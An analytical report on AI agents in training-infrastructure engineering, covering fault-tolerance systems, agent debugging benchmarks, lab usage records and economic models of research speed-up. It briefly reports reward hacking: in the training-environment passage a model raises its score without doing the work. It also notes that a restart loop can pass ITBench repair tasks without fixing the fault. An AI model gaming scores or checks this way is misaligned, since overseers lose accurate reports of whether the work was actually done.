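MegaScale, a training system that ByteDance and Peking University described in 2024, runs a program on every machine that regularly reports the machine's condition to a central controller. When a report is missing or abnormal, the controller pauses the job and runs a fixed set of tests on the machines, such as sending data between the chips in a machine and between neighbouring machines. It then replaces any machines that fail and restarts the job from the latest checkpoint.

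MegaScale's developers reported that the system automatically detected, located and recovered from more than 90% of faults. Detection and testing took less than 10 minutes on average, and the job then took up to 15 minutes to get back to where it had stopped. One production run on more than 10,000 GPUs recovered over 100 times in several weeks.

The same team used timing records to find slow machines. About 0.5% of the machines took about 10% longer than the others to do the same calculations, and because of the lockstep, they held back the whole job. Removing them made the speed consistent from run to run. The timing tools were conventional software, but people had to work out what the pattern meant and decide what to do.

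ByteDance's later system, ByteRobust, more readily acts without knowing the exact cause of a failure. If a hang seems to come from a group of machines that work closely together, the system replaces the whole group, including machines that are probably healthy, and resumes training. Engineers can then test the removed machines while the run continues. ByteDance reported that one three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent 97% of its time on useful training.

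Engineers also cause failures by changing the code during a run. One reason they make these changes is that settings tuned in small trials often work poorly at full scale, as Wan and colleagues point out. If a job fails soon after such a change, automatic rollback to the old code can restore it, but doesn't identify the faulty line.

TrainCheck, a 2025 research tool, detects some silent errors. It uses short training jobs that work correctly to infer rules that should hold in any correct run, then checks those rules during a new run. For example, when several chips hold copies of the same parameter, the copies should stay identical after every update. In a test on 20 real silent errors, TrainCheck detected 18 within one update. It also found six previously unknown bugs. A broken rule usually suggests where to look, but an engineer still has to trace the cause. TrainCheck can only detect faults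 that break one of its rules, so it may miss a poor training recipe.

Engineers could still use all of these tools if they stopped using agents. The tools mostly monitor runs and locate faulty machines, and do much less to prove causes. Failures they can't resolve are expensive even when rare. If 10% of Llama 3's 419 unexpected interruptions had each needed three hours of investigation by one engineer, the total would have been about 126 hours, or three weeks of one person's work. But if all 16,384 chips had sat idle during each investigation, each interruption would have cost about $147,000 in chip time, at $3 per chip-hour. A company that gave up agents might therefore notice the longer stoppages well before the extra salaries.

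### Agents on real research bugs

Since 2025, OpenAI has tested its models on failures from its own research. The first test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, consisted of 20 research and engineering bottlenecks that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. Some had affected large training runs. The model received the code and the records of the run and had to explain problems such as odd training metrics or an unexpected drop in performance. OpenAI's 2025 models solved very few of the 20 problems.

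OpenAI has since dropped the test because a review found that some of its problems could not be solved under the test conditions. The low scores therefore understate the models' ability, although nobody outside OpenAI can tell by how much. Because the test was dropped, its scores also can't be used to measure how fast agents have improved at diagnosis.

Its replacement, the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41, which OpenAI describes as a meaningful improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol. With so few bugs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 88%, assuming the 41 are a random sample of similar bugs. The evaluation also includes six tasks in which a model has to rediscover misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments without a hint about what to look for.

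This is the strongest public evidence that agents can diagnose failed AI experiments, but it doesn't compare them with people working under the same conditions. The researchers' times come from the original incidents, when the researchers may have been waiting for chips, working on other things or unaware of the bug. OpenAI could include only bugs that someone had eventually understood, so the researchers' success rate is 100% by design. Failures that nobody ever explained are missing, so we don't know how much an agent would help with them.

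Identifying a cause from a set of files also doesn't prove that it is the right one. In the November version of the test, the model receives code and logs from a failed experiment and has to identify the cause, according to the parts of the GPT-6.2 system card that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The grader already knows what went wrong, but an engineer with a live failure may have to rerun the job to find out whether a convincing explanation is right.

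The speed-up from using an agent can be much smaller when its explanations are slow to check. Suppose an engineer would need eight hours to find a bug, while an agent needs half an hour and is right 78% of the time, with the engineer taking over when it is wrong. If a wrong answer is obvious at once, the average time falls from 8 hours to 2.3, a speed-up of 3.5. If every explanation instead needs a four-hour rerun to confirm it, the engineer working alone takes 12 hours. With the agent, the average is 4.5 hours plus a 22% chance of spending another 12, or about 7.1 hours, a speed-up of 1.7.

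OpenAI's debugging test covers research experiments in general, many of which are probably much smaller than a full training run. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI warns that good results on its small NanoGPT task do not demonstrate an ability to run pretraining at the largest scale. Similar caution applies to the debugging test, because an agent that searches a large codebase well may still be unable to find one bad chip among 16,384.

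### What agents miss in cloud systems

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed public test of agents on live failures, covers ordinary cloud services. In each of its 90 problems, the researchers deliberately break a running application, such as a hotel-booking site, or the infrastructure it runs on. The agent can read logs and performance measurements and change the system. It first submits a diagnosis, which a language model grades against the known cause. The grader agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. The agent then tries to repair the system, and a program checks whether the repair worked.

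The agents ran each problem three times. In some runs the researchers also added noise: brief, harmless faults unrelated to the real one.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Both, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
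| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

Stratus, an agent built for operations work, was best at repair partly because it can undo a failed attempt and try again. All of these models are now several generations old, so current ones would probably score higher.

Agents often repaired the system without first diagnosing the problem correctly. Stratus with Sonnet repaired the system in 78.5% of runs but got both the diagnosis and the repair right in only 54.8%, so its first diagnosis was wrong in about three in ten of its successful repairs. Sometimes the agent worked out the real cause after its first attempt had failed. At other times it recognised a familiar symptom and applied a standard remedy without understanding the problem.

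Restarting is one such remedy, and it can pass a test as well as mislead an engineer. In ITBench, an earlier benchmark, a simple loop that repeatedly restarts parts of the application can "solve" 8 of the 18 repair problems without fixing the defect. Restarting a training job can likewise appear to fix the problem if it happens to move the job off a bad machine, or if the fault is intermittent.

Noise made every agent worse at diagnosis. Clark and colleagues call the agents greedy because the agents treated the first plausible abnormality they found as the cause. In several cases, an agent found evidence of the real fault but ignored it because it didn't fit the harmless fault the agent was pursuing. Logs from a large training cluster always contain some minor faults, so agents with this habit would be likely to misdiagnose failures there.

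The agents did worst on 13 problems of types missing from earlier benchmarks, such as hardware faults and failures with several interacting causes. Claude Code got both parts right in 28.2% of runs, Stratus with Sonnet in 17.9% and Codex in 15.4%. These percentages are rough, since Claude Code's rate on the same problems rose to 48.7% with noise, more likely by chance than because the noise helped.

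To test one hardware problem especially relevant to training, the researchers made a disk return occasional read errors. In every run, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling and never suggested checking the disk. The evidence would have been in the operating system's log and the disk's health report. A better checklist might well fix this particular omission.

*Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) gives some support for that idea. It analysed 5,000 attempts by agents to diagnose faults in applications made of many small services. Agents that named the right service often could not reconstruct how the fault had spread to the others. In failed attempts, agents more often investigated parts of the system that the fault hadn't affected, or retrieved the decisive evidence and did not use it. A prototype designed to prevent the common mistakes improved accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1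 percentage points in each of the 14 combinations of models and agent programs tested. So the agents failed partly because of their method, which developers can improve without a better model. But the measured gain was in locating faults, and an agent may still be wrong about why they happened.

### Why training clusters are different

Diagnosis is in some ways easier in a training run than in a cloud service. The machines do nearly identical work at the same time, so a healthy machine's measurements should look like its neighbours'. A program can compare thousands of machines and flag the exception. The services behind a hotel-booking site do different jobs, so a busy one may look nothing like the rest even when it is healthy.

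Training is also harder because the whole job usually waits while an engineer investigates, whereas a cloud service usually has spare copies that can keep answering requests. A program can confirm within minutes that a website is answering requests again, but a training run can restart without errors and still have the bug that will make the final model worse.

Hardware caused most of the interruptions in the Llama 3 run, and SREGym's agents were weak on hardware faults. This weakness matters mainly for chips that miscalculate or fail only now and then, because conventional tools are already good at finding hardware that fails clearly. Agents seem strongest on software bugs, and with a training team's full codebase and history they could probably do better than they did in SREGym.

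### Agents on live training runs

*SIGMA* (2025), a training system for new and still unreliable kinds of chips, combines agents with conventional tools to diagnose faults. One agent examines measurements from a cluster and proposes an explanation for a fault. Another writes Python code to test that explanation against the data. Because healthy machines give similar readings, the code can test a hypothesis such as "this machine has a memory problem" by checking whether the machine's memory readings differ from those of its peers.

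SIGMA's agents also write new rules for detecting faults. They compare data from the incident with data from similar jobs that had the opposite outcome, and revise the rule when it produces wrong results. Filtering the data first reduces the cost of the language models. Writing rules suits agents well because engineers can test a rule on past incidents before they trust it. The rules are also ordinary code, so they could keep running even if the company stopped using agents.

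Aidan Clark, a vice-president at OpenAI, said that the company had used earlier models to oversee the training of GPT-6 Astra, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI випустила GPT-6 Astra*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents have also taken over some troubleshooting from the company's internal support teams, but this doesn't establish how often an agent can explain a divergence. Nor does the 79% success rate that OpenAI estimates for monitoring runs measure that, because an agent may do well at monitoring by noticing that the loss has jumped and calling an engineer, who then has to work out why.

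Companies with large clusters could compare agents and engineers fairly, because they have records of hundreds of past failures, including the logs, the code and the eventual explanation. They could give the same failures to engineers with agents, engineers without them and agents alone, and allow each group the same number of reruns. The time and number of reruns each group needed to find the cause would show whether agents make better first guesses or only faster ones.

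## What do AI companies' own records show about agents in research engineering?

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed almost half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that its researchers gave them, twice the share they had completed in March. They did well at monitoring training runs but badly at building much of the software used for those runs. Company records like these cover real work on private code and shared clusters, which benchmarks leave out. But the records mostly count successes, lines of code and hours of use, so they give little direct evidence of how much time the agents save.

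### How OpenAI judges success

OpenAI published accounts of its agents' work in September and November. In both, "researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including the people who build its infrastructure, so their figures cover a good deal of training engineering.

For the September account, OpenAI used an AI classifier to label coding sessions by whether the agent had done what the researcher asked. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving them out can affect the success rate. If an agent succeeds at 40 tasks, fails at 40 and has an unclear outcome on 20, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

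A classifier that reads only the coding session can also miss silent errors such as SmolLM3's random-seed bug, which appear only later.

The November account used an updated method and gave these rates for tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, the agents were doing better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned to agents, so the figures don't isolate changes in capability.

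### Good at monitoring, poor at serving code

The agents' success rates between August and mid-October varied widely with the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Completed without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
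| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

OpenAI's summary highlights the rates for monitoring, launching and serving code. The rates for technical questions and environments come from an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the 43% for research infrastructure, along with 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. These categories are broad, so the 43% may cover a wider range of work than the other rows in the table.

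When an agent monitors a run or answers a question, it produces a report. It has to read the right logs or code and describe them correctly, but the report doesn't have to work with anything else. The classifier may also miss a wrong answer if the researcher accepts it.

Launching a run leaves less room for error because one wrong setting can spoil it. An agent that gets each of ten settings right 90% of the time will get all ten right only about 35% of the time, so it could fail at most launches despite being good at each step. This calculation is an illustration, not OpenAI's explanation.

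A training environment is a set of automatically scored tasks used for reinforcement learning. Whoever builds one has to anticipate how a model might raise the score without doing the work, as GPT-5.5 did with its ReLU kernel. No quick test can show that an environment is free of such loopholes.

The rate for serving code is low even though the best agent beat expert engineers on the kernel benchmarks. This may be because a benchmark gives the agent one isolated operation, a correct version to compare with and a timer. In a serving system, the agent may have to change several connected programs and work out how to test them. Task length could also explain part of the pattern, if researchers mostly give agents short monitoring tasks and long serving tasks.

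These differences make the overall trend harder to interpret. According to the September account, researchers used agents mainly for research and infrastructure code in January, and then their use grew notably for technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. Suppose agents succeed at 75% of those tasks and 33% of all others. If those tasks grow from 10% to 30% of the total, the overall success rate rises from 37% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. A shift like this may have contributed to the rise in the rates, but it would have to be very large to explain a doubling.

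### More agents per researcher

OpenAI values its researchers' use of agents at the prices it charges customers. The daily figures for the median researcher and for the one at the 90th percentile rose quickly:

| | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

At the $150 an hour that METR used for expert work, $2,400 would buy 16 hours, or two people for a day. But OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to run its own models. Its researchers also have little reason to economise. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's Codex agent, notes that OpenAI sets no limit on its employees' use. Some of the increase could also come from a switch to more expensive models. The spending shows that researchers find agents worth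 using, but not that each extra dollar produces a dollar's worth of research.

At OpenAI, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or about 46 hours, per researcher per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). That is possible only because agents run in parallel, and two thirds of researchers had at least four running at once at their daily peak. But The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) points out that running time measures activity and is little indication of quality.

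In the six months before the September account, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November rates count only unaided successes, so they leave out tasks that agents completed with help. If half of all successes on these tasks still needed help in October, the 35% that agents completed alone would imply a total success rate of about 70%. The proportion needing help has probably fallen as the models have improved, so 70% may be too high.

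Researchers interviewed for the November account complained of "AI slop" that they had to review closely before using it at scale. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. Yet 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll said they would rather have OpenAI's newest internal model than a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In a larger survey, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. Evidently, an agent can be very useful even if it fails at most long tasks when left alone.

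### Fewer questions for support teams

OpenAI's clearest sign that work is moving from people to agents comes from its internal support. Researchers used to post in a chat channel when their experiments broke or they couldn't get the infrastructure to work. One of the main channels now gets fewer new posts per day, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the requests have moved to. Attendance at several teams' troubleshooting office hours also dropped in 2026. One team stopped holding them and now spends the time improving its systems.

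This saves time for both the researcher, who doesn't wait for an answer, and the support engineer, who doesn't have to give one. A speed-up factor based only on the researcher's task would leave out the support engineer's time. OpenAI does not estimate the hours saved. Better documentation or more stable systems could also have reduced the number of questions. OpenAI says colleagues report the link to agents, which is consistent with the 72% success rate on technical questions.

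The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August 2026. But OpenAI's computing power had grown a lot since 2025, so researchers would probably have run more experiments even without agents.

### Google's and Anthropic's records

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It does find that AI is automating some parts of the work, with humans still involved. Google has also released a chart of success rates by task length, like OpenAI's, but it covers only one period and so can't show a trend.

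Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's Claude models had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company's filing to go public puts that multiple above 45 for July to September, and Claude's share of code contributions above 90% in September.

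A jump from 8 to 45 in one quarter probably doesn't mean that engineers became more than five times as productive. The first figure is for the typical engineer, while the second is an average, which a few people running very many agents could raise. The filing also doesn't define a contribution or specify how much of the generated code reaches production without human edits, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026).

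Anthropic says the factor of eight almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, it asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. According to a guess in a 2025 post quoted on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Models have improved greatly since then, but that reason still applies.

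Anthropic also reports that in May, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. A separate Claude model judged the sessions and counted only those that clearly succeeded without corrections. This figure can't be directly compared with OpenAI's rates, which are much lower, because Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI by how long they would take a person.

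In one task in this group, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude changed one environment setting at a time until it had isolated an obscure debugging flag, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days, a speedup of roughly 8 to 12 times if a day means eight working hours. The task suited an agent because it could test each guess with little effort and the jobs either crashed or didn't. Anthropic also picked the case as an example, so it is better evidence of what agents can do than of what they usually do.

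Anthropic also tested how well models choose the next step in research, including during a diagnosis. It found 129 moments in real research sessions, such as investigations of a crashing training run, when the researcher took an unhelpful detour. It gave models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. A Claude model that could see how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the Claude judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

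If a share w of a researcher's choices are weak, these two rates imply that the model's suggestion is better with probability 0.64w + 0.20(1 − w). This exceeds one half only when w is above 68%. Most researchers presumably make weak choices less often than that, so they would do worse by always following the model. They could still benefit from asking it for a second opinion when an investigation stalls.

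In a narrower test, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating these results as real-world training speed-ups, because they depend on how much the starting code can be improved. In the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had already removed most of the waste, Opus 4.8 gained only about 1.5%.

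### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic also estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which corresponds to level 4 on Epoch AI's automation scale. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude did at least large portions of the task, under close direction, in more than 90% of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any of it.

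IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude then investigated how people carried out each type and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation. Anthropic weighted the types by the human working time they involved. The result depends heavily on Claude's judgement of its own role, though people at the company could check a sample of the ratings against their own experience.

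Anthropic's 26% comes from an index that covers the whole range of work, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate only for tasks that researchers chose to give to an agent. If OpenAI's researchers gave agents half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents would complete only 23% of all such tasks on their own.

Human attention limits what the agents can do. Agents at Anthropic spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. In a five-hour session, the agent would work for one hour and wait for four, so a model twice as fast would save only half an hour. Work on setting up, directing and supervising AI also grew, from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. METR had access to much more of the company's evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October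 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative.

### Why task lengths shrink to minutes at 80% success

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam quantifies the gap between these records and METR's chart. Naam interprets the records as showing that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR's chart had reached four hours at the same success rate by early 2026.

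Naam also extends METR's chart to newer models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The 80% time horizon has roughly doubled with each five-point rise in the index. The resulting estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's workplace figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam says the gap is growing, because the 80% task length at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

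OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check with METR's formula, P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). This assumes typical task lengths of 2.8 hours in the shorter group and 5.7 hours in the longer one. In October, agents succeeded on 46% of the shorter tasks and 35% of the longer ones, so the ratio of failures to successes was 1.17 in the first group and 1.86 in the second. Roughly doubling the task length therefore multiplied the ratio by about 1.58, which makes β about 0.66 and the 50% horizon h about 2.2 hours, a little less than the rough three hours estimated from the 46% rate alone. The same calculation for March gives a β of about 1.

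| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The task length at a 50% success rate more than doubled in seven months, while the length at 80% hardly changed. Naam started from OpenAI's more detailed data and adjusted it upwards, so the exact match at 16 minutes is partly luck. The calculation also extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those it was fitted to. If the October success rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% length would have been 24 minutes.

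Still, the pattern is plausible. Agents have become much better at long tasks but still fail at some short ones, perhaps because the request was unclear, a tool broke or the task was impossible. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent that succeeds at 80% of the rest will succeed at only 72% overall. The October curve reaches 80% at 16 minutes and 72% at 32 minutes. Naam allows for such cases, but the answer depends a lot on how many there are.

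METR's times are also longer because they reflect what a generally skilled programmer needs, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. If the estimates of human time at OpenAI assume someone who knows the code, this difference could shrink a 33-fold gap to about threefold, so it probably does not explain the whole gap. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on the organisation's own work tasks, and none met its standard for employees.

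Some comparisons between benchmarks and workplaces confuse the time a person would need for a task with the time an agent runs. In a passage that Ftrain reposted, Anthropic contrasts METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with its own finding that 99.9% of Claude Code's turns ended within about 42 minutes. METR's figure is human time and Anthropic's is the agent's running time, so an agent could do five hours of human work within such a turn. Naam's comparison avoids this mistake because both of its figures use human time.

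Researchers also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which can hold down the success rate. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who delegated at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Those users were customers outside OpenAI, but its researchers have probably started delegating harder tasks too. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this effect, since a four-hour task can be routine or very unusual.

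Naam is probably right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can reliably finish alone at work. But agents that seldom succeed unaided can still save a researcher substantial time. A quick first attempt can be useful even when agents are less than 80% reliable, especially if a short correction is enough to fix it.

### From a success rate to time saved

The time a task takes with an agent depends on what happens after a failure. It can be written as

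time with agent = r + (1 − p)(1 − c)T

where T is the time the task takes by hand, p is the agent's success rate, r is the time a person spends on the request and on checking the result, and c is the share of the work that a failed attempt still gets done. The speed-up factor is T divided by this total.

The table applies the formula to a three-hour task with half an hour for the request and checking. The success rates are OpenAI's, and the other numbers are assumptions.

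| Success rate | Speed-up if failures are useless | Speed-up if failures do half the work | Speed-up if failures do 80% of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% (monitoring runs) | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 43% (research infrastructure) | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 25% (serving code) | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

An agent with a 25% success rate could therefore save almost no time or make the work three times as fast. It could also slow people down. If each failed attempt did nothing useful and took an extra hour to undo, the average three-hour task in serving code would take 3.5 hours.

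Slow checking shrinks these gains, as it does in diagnosis. If writing the request and checking the result took two hours instead of half an hour, a 79% success rate would give a speed-up of only 1.1 times, assuming failed attempts are useless.

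## How much of an engineering speed-up reaches the pace of model development?

Only part of an engineering speed-up reaches the pace of model development, and public estimates of how much are rough. In one economic model, the eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic makes AI research about 1.7 times as fast. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Both estimates cover research and engineering together, so they don't show how much of the gain came from work on training infrastructure.

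### The steps that agents don't speed up

Suppose a team needs ten days to complete one experiment: four to write the code, four to wait for the chips and run it, and two to interpret the result and decide what to try next. If agents make the coding four times as fast, the cycle takes seven days, which is 1.43 times as fast. Waiting for the chips and running the experiment then takes up 57% of the cycle, up from 40%. If agents also made the interpretation four times as fast, the cycle would take 5.5 days, and that share would rise to 73%.

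Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to describe the limits of parallel computing, gives the general rule:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time that a change affects, and s is how many times as fast that part becomes.

| Share of the time affected | Speed-up if that part goes 4× as fast | If it goes 10× as fast | If it takes no time at all |
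|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.60 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 2.50 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

Making engineering 10 times as fast instead of 4 times adds very little to the pace of model development when engineering takes up only 30% of the time. Speeding up a larger share of the work helps more.

A team can do other work while an experiment runs. But if the chips are already busy, preparing four times as many experiments mostly makes the queue longer. The team still gains something if it can tell which quarter of the experiments is worth running.

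Training infrastructure is unusual because better engineering can also shorten the time on the chips. If faster kernels and fewer stoppages cut the four days on the chips by 10%, the seven-day cycle falls to 6.6 days. The agents would have to cut the remaining day of coding to 0.6 days to save as much time.

### Whether labour can replace compute

Companies can change the mix of labour and compute they use for research, whereas Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of steps. Engineers can spend a week reducing the compute an experiment needs, or save that week by using more chips to try many settings. How much a labour speed-up accelerates research therefore depends on how easily labour and compute can replace each other.

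Economists call two inputs strict complements if neither is any use without more of the other, like left and right shoes. Perfect substitutes can replace each other at a constant rate, like butter and margarine. A common assumption in between, called Cobb–Douglas, multiplies the inputs together. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested this version for AI research:

pace of research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

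The table starts from a company whose labour and compute are in balance, holds compute fixed, and changes only the effective amount of labour.

| Assumption | Pace if labour is 4× as productive | Pace if labour is a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Strict complements | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Cobb–Douglas | 2.14 | 0.47 |
| Perfect substitutes, with the same weights | 2.65 | 0.59 |

If labour and chips are strict complements, the company gains nothing from more productive labour, because it has no spare chips to run more experiments. But it loses three quarters of its pace if labour becomes a quarter as productive, because most of its chips sit idle. So a company that measured only a small gain when it introduced agents could lose a lot by giving them up, especially if it had since bought enough chips to keep agent-assisted researchers busy.

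A real company would fall between the two extremes. In the first weeks after losing its agents, it would probably be closer to the strict-complements case, because it can't quickly redesign its experiments to need less engineering. Over a year it could adapt more.

### From eight times the code to less than three times the research

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output to estimate how much more its researchers achieve with AI. In Kwa's definition, a factor of 2 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything twice as fast, including thinking and meetings. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the same definition and calls it very unlikely that AI had reached a factor of 4 at Anthropic, which was the median answer in the company's March staff survey.

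The simplest version of Kwa's model multiplies code by all other work:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of the values people considered reasonable when asked. If code output rises by a factor of 8 and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

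This version assumes Cobb–Douglas, so Kwa also tried a formula that covers the range from complements to substitutes:

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

U is the gain in a researcher's output, and g is how many times as much code a researcher produces per hour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily code and other work replace each other. For strict complements, σ is 0 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. If coding is four times as fast (g = 4), U is 1.6 when σ is 0, 2 as σ approaches 1, and 2.5 when σ is 2. These values match the figures for the engineer who split a 40-hour week between code changes and diagnoses.

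Nobody outside Anthropic knows g, but Kwa could work it out for each value of σ from the eightfold rise in output.

| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in researcher output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The last column hardly changes because two effects offset each other. If code can't replace other work, researchers shift hours from coding to other work, so AI must have made them extremely fast at coding for them to produce eight times as much code. If code can replace other work, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough to explain the same output.

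Strict complements would allow code output to double at most, so Kwa rules them out. Kwa also considers a value of 0.3 implausible, because researchers at Anthropic surely spend more than 3.5% of their time coding. This reasoning assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly. If they write extra code because it has become easy or enjoyable, high output is weak evidence of the code's value, and other work could still be a strict bottleneck.

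Some of the model's other assumptions affect the result more than σ does. With β at 0.3 instead of 0.5, an eightfold rise in code gives a 1.9-fold gain, and with β at 0.7 it gives a 4.3-fold gain. Kwa acknowledges being quite uncertain about this share. Kwa also treats the eightfold rise as an average over everyone who contributes code, while Anthropic describes it as a rise in the typical engineer's output.

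The quality of the code is a larger problem. Kwa considers several ways in which eight times as many lines could amount to less than eight times as much useful code:

- AI may write more lines for the same function. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers who had tasks in both conditions added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with an interval from 1.22 to 2.57. If the same were true at Anthropic, useful output would have risen about 4.4 times.
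- AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code. When Kwa allowed for this, the gain in researcher output fell to between 2.33 and 2.66. With the correction for longer code as well, it fell to between 1.84 and 2.08.
- Some of the extra code may go into "Cadillac tasks". Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching long agent runs, and redoing a project's entire statistical method just to check one result.

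Together, these doubts are one reason others at METR disagree with Kwa. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it is nearly worthless, useful output has risen only about 2.7 times, and the simple formula gives a gain of 1.6. The original estimate of 2.83 could also be too low, because the model includes no speed-up from AI in work other than coding. If that work went 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5 seems reasonable but could easily be too high, since nobody has measured how much of the new code is useful.

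With the later multiple of 45, from Anthropic's filing to go public, the formula gives too wide a range to be much help. The gain is 3.7 if σ is 0.5 and 12.2 if σ is 2. Kwa's estimates stay close together only because σ has almost no effect when output has risen about 7.4 times.

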